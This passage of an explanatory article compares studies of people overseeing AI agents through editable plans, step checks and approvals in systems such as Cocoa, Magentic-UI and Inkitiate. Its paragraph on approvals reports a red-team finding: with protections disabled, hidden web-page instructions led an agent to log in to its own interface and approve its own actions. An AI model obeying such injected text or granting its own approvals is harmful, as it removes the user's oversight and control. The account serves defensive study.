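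A weakness of the score is that it depends on the plan's quality, while the question was about the outcome. The trip plan had a top rating, but without user involvement it led to a correct result only 6% of the time. The credit card plan was rated 3 but led to a correct result 78% of the time. Someone who trusted both plans would score 1 for the trip and 0 for the credit card.

He and colleagues also compared people's trust in the execution with the actual results. Calibrated trust was higher here, at 0.64 to 0.66, but again did not differ significantly between the groups, so having control over the actions did not measurably improve people's judgment of them.

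### One plan rescued, another damaged

The overall averages hide large differences between tasks. The table shows how often each group got a correct result in three of them.

| | Neither | Checking actions | Editing plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Alarms (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip (correct plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then exchange another 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan's first main step was to log in, and its second covered both transactions. Since the agent carried out one action per main step, it bought the 10,000 euros and stopped. The solution was to split the second step in two.

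A human assistant could have followed the original plan without trouble. Participants had to remember a rule from the tutorial about how the software read plans to see the problem. Most of those who could edit the plan still failed the task.

Checking the actions couldn't help, because users could replace an action but not add one the plan had left out. Some people noticed the problem during execution, when they could no longer change the plan. In the two groups that couldn't edit, 11% and 20% had distrusted the plan, but 48% and 44% distrusted the execution.

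The alarm plan needed no changes. He and colleagues don't report which edits did the damage, but a reasonable-looking edit could have done it. Someone might think steps 2 and 3 described the same change and delete step 2. The agent would then set the evening alarm without cancelling the morning one, and both would ring on Thursday. Deleting was the most common use of the editing buttons across all tasks (394 times, compared with 183 additions and 126 splits). Deleting a step also removed all the details beneath it, and participants asked for an undo button.

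Bad edits seem to have caused the failures. When the researchers left out plans that had become worse, the success rate in the group that could only edit rose from 75% to 94%, almost the same as with no user involvement. The comparison isn't completely fair, since careful people may have been less likely to damage a plan, but it suggests that the agent could handle the task when people didn't make the plan worse.

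In the trip task, the agent planned to draw up several routes through Japan, have the user choose one, and book hotels. When it ran automatically, it usually chose the first route itself and booked hotels for it, although only the second route met the user's requirements. Nobody could have found this mistake by reading the plan, because the routes didn't exist yet. People who checked the actions could see the agent's choice and replace it, which is why their success rate was higher, but more than three quarters of them still got a wrong result.

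### What carries over to newer agents

The exact success rates are weak evidence about agents in late 2026. Of the 235 failures with a top-rated plan, 48.9% involved wrong settings and 48.5% occurred because GPT-3.5-turbo failed to produce a valid action. Current models make such basic errors far less often. The limit of one action per step was also specific to this software, and an agent without it could have completed both currency transactions from the original plan.

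People's tendency to trust a plan because it reads well is more likely to carry over, since newer models write at least as fluently. The harm from editing good plans could even become more important as agents improve. Suppose a share *p* of an agent's plans are correct. If editing raises the success rate of flawed plans by *g* percentage points and lowers that of correct plans by *l* points, the overall change is

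(1 − *p*)*g* − *pl*.

Editing helps overall only when *p*, the share of plans that are correct, is below *g*/(*g* + *l*), where *g* is the gain from editing when the plan is wrong and *l* is the loss when it is correct. When the agent ran automatically, editing gained 10 points in the currency task and lost 20 in the alarm task. At those rates, it would help overall only if fewer than a third of the plans were correct. When people also checked the actions, editing gained 13 points and lost 7, so the threshold would be 65%.

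These thresholds come from only one task of each kind, and other pairs of tasks would give different ones. Whatever the thresholds, a better agent gives people more correct plans to damage and fewer flawed ones to repair. The formula also gives every failure equal weight. If a flawed plan could send money to the wrong account, occasionally repairing one might justify damaging several correct plans for setting an alarm.

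The experiment also left out one of the main reasons to edit a plan, which is to add preferences that even a perfect planner couldn't follow without being told. Every task had a fixed right answer, whereas a real user might prefer a later flight or a particular shop.

### Changing the plan along the way

The participant who left most plans alone wanted to work in cycles, "plan, test, observe, back to planning", but participants in the experiment could not revise a plan once execution had begun. Other systems allow this. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent for researchers that works inside a document. A user highlights a question, such as how AI agents could ask people for feedback, and chooses one of several proposed plans. The plan appears as a bulleted list, and the user can assign each step to the agent or to themselves.

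Users can run the whole plan or pause after each step. They can also edit a step's output, for example by removing irrelevant papers from a search before the agent summarises the rest. If they rewrite a step and the later ones no longer make sense, Cocoa replaces them. A user who notices halfway through that a step is missing can add it, which people in the currency task couldn't do.

In a within-subjects study, 16 researchers used Cocoa and a chatbot to work on questions from their own projects. Both systems used the same agent, based on GPT-4o. The researchers found Cocoa easier to steer (a median rating of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for the chatbot, p = 0.005). Ratings of ease of use and usefulness did not differ significantly.

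People edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed and added another 12. On average, they deleted 2.1 of the 12.9 papers, topics or other items that a step produced. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent's results were reasonably precise, but people may also have kept irrelevant items they hadn't noticed. Nobody independently checked whether the edits improved the answers. The chatbot had no plan for people to read, so the higher rating for steering could have come from seeing the plan, editing it, or being able to pause.

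In the lab, most people gave every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity and partly because time was short. When seven of them used Cocoa on their own work for a week, they kept more steps for themselves, such as reading papers closely or deciding what was new about an idea. One kept the final step because it concerned the project's main innovation, and said "I don't trust the agent" with that. They relied on the agent more selectively than if they had accepted or rejected a whole plan, but the study didn't measure whether they kept the right steps.

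### Help from a simulated user

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft prototype that can browse the web, write code and work with files. The user edits and accepts a plan before the agent starts, as in He and colleagues' experiment, but one step can involve many actions. If the agent runs into trouble, it can propose a new plan for the user to approve. The user can also interrupt at any time, take over the browser, and hand it back.

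Magentic-UI's developers mark some kinds of action, such as uploading a file, as always needing the user's approval, and others, such as scrolling, as never needing it. For the rest, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether approval is needed.

To measure how much user involvement helps, the researchers had another language model play the user on 162 questions from GAIA, a test that can require web searches, calculations and reading files. The agent, running on GPT-4o, answered 30.3% correctly on its own, 42.6% with a simulated user based on a stronger model, and 51.9% with a simulated user that had notes on each question, including a human-written plan for solving it.

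The simulated user also supplied the final answer whenever the agent failed to give one, which happened on 18% of the questions in the version with notes. Some of the improvement may have come from the simulated user answering those questions. Mozannar and colleagues call the results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real people can step in at any time. But the benefit from real users could well be smaller, because they don't usually have a worked solution and can damage a good plan, as they did in the alarm task.

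Twelve people tried Magentic-UI in a separate study with no comparison condition. They had it order a pizza, collect tuna recipes and compare aquarium ticket prices at the same time. They gave it a usability score of 74.58 out of 100, but the study didn't measure how accurate the results were or how much people's corrections improved them.

Seven of the 12 people edited plans before execution, usually to add personal preferences. Tasks with fixed answers can't show this benefit. Several people thought the agent followed the plans well, but three were disappointed that it hadn't taken their changes into account. An editable plan can therefore give people a sense of control that the agent's behaviour doesn't justify. Four people wanted to return to a completed step, change it, and rerun the task from there, as Cocoa allows.

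Participants didn't always correct the mistakes they noticed. One saw that the agent was looking up aquarium prices somewhere other than the official website, which "kinda defeats the point", but decided to trust it anyway. Another saw that the agent had found only five of the six recipes and thought that was probably good enough. Accepting five recipes may have been sensible, since a missing recipe matters little. Trusting the price was over-reliance if it turned out to be wrong, since the participant had reason to suspect it.

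Approvals can also protect against websites that try to hijack an agent. None of 24 simulated attacks succeeded against Magentic-UI with its normal protections, which included approvals and isolation from the user's own files and accounts. When the researchers switched the protections off, hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent log in to its own interface and approve its own actions, so approvals are useful only if the agent can't grant them itself.

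### A 2026 agent without an editable plan

*Inkitiate* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) uses a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and keeps users involved in a different way. It describes a digital canvas where people instruct an agent by writing and drawing with a stylus, for example by circling one day of an itinerary and writing what should change. While the agent works, a card beside the request shows how it has interpreted the instruction, which materials it is using and what it is doing. Users can stop the agent or answer its questions, but they can't edit a list of steps.

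In one example, a user asks for an illustrated map of Odysseus's journey, hoping to find an existing map online. The card's one-line interpretation of the request shows that the agent is about to draw a new one. The user stops it, adds a mark that tells it to search, and resubmits the request. Checking this line takes less effort than checking a whole plan, and the user can't delete a correct step by accident. But the card might not reveal a missing step in a longer task.

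The researchers first ran 34 test requests three times each, and all 102 runs produced acceptable results. The GPT-3.5-turbo agent was much less reliable, although its tasks were different. Eighteen people then used Inkitiate, first on set tasks and then on their own projects. All 18 brought useful material onto the canvas, and 16 completed tasks such as comparing or explaining it. Only seven completed the optional final task of arranging papers into a visual structure, partly because some ran out of time.

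People rated the system's usability at 5.93 out of 7 and reported a low workload. The study had no comparison condition, and it doesn't report how often people stopped the agent or whether their corrections led to better results.

The agent still got some requests wrong. One person asked about the song "Sugar" in a text that listed eight songs, and the agent's answer covered all eight. Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agent had misunderstood which song the person meant or had understood but answered too broadly. The card could have revealed a misunderstanding while the agent was still working, but it would have looked correct if the agent had understood the request.
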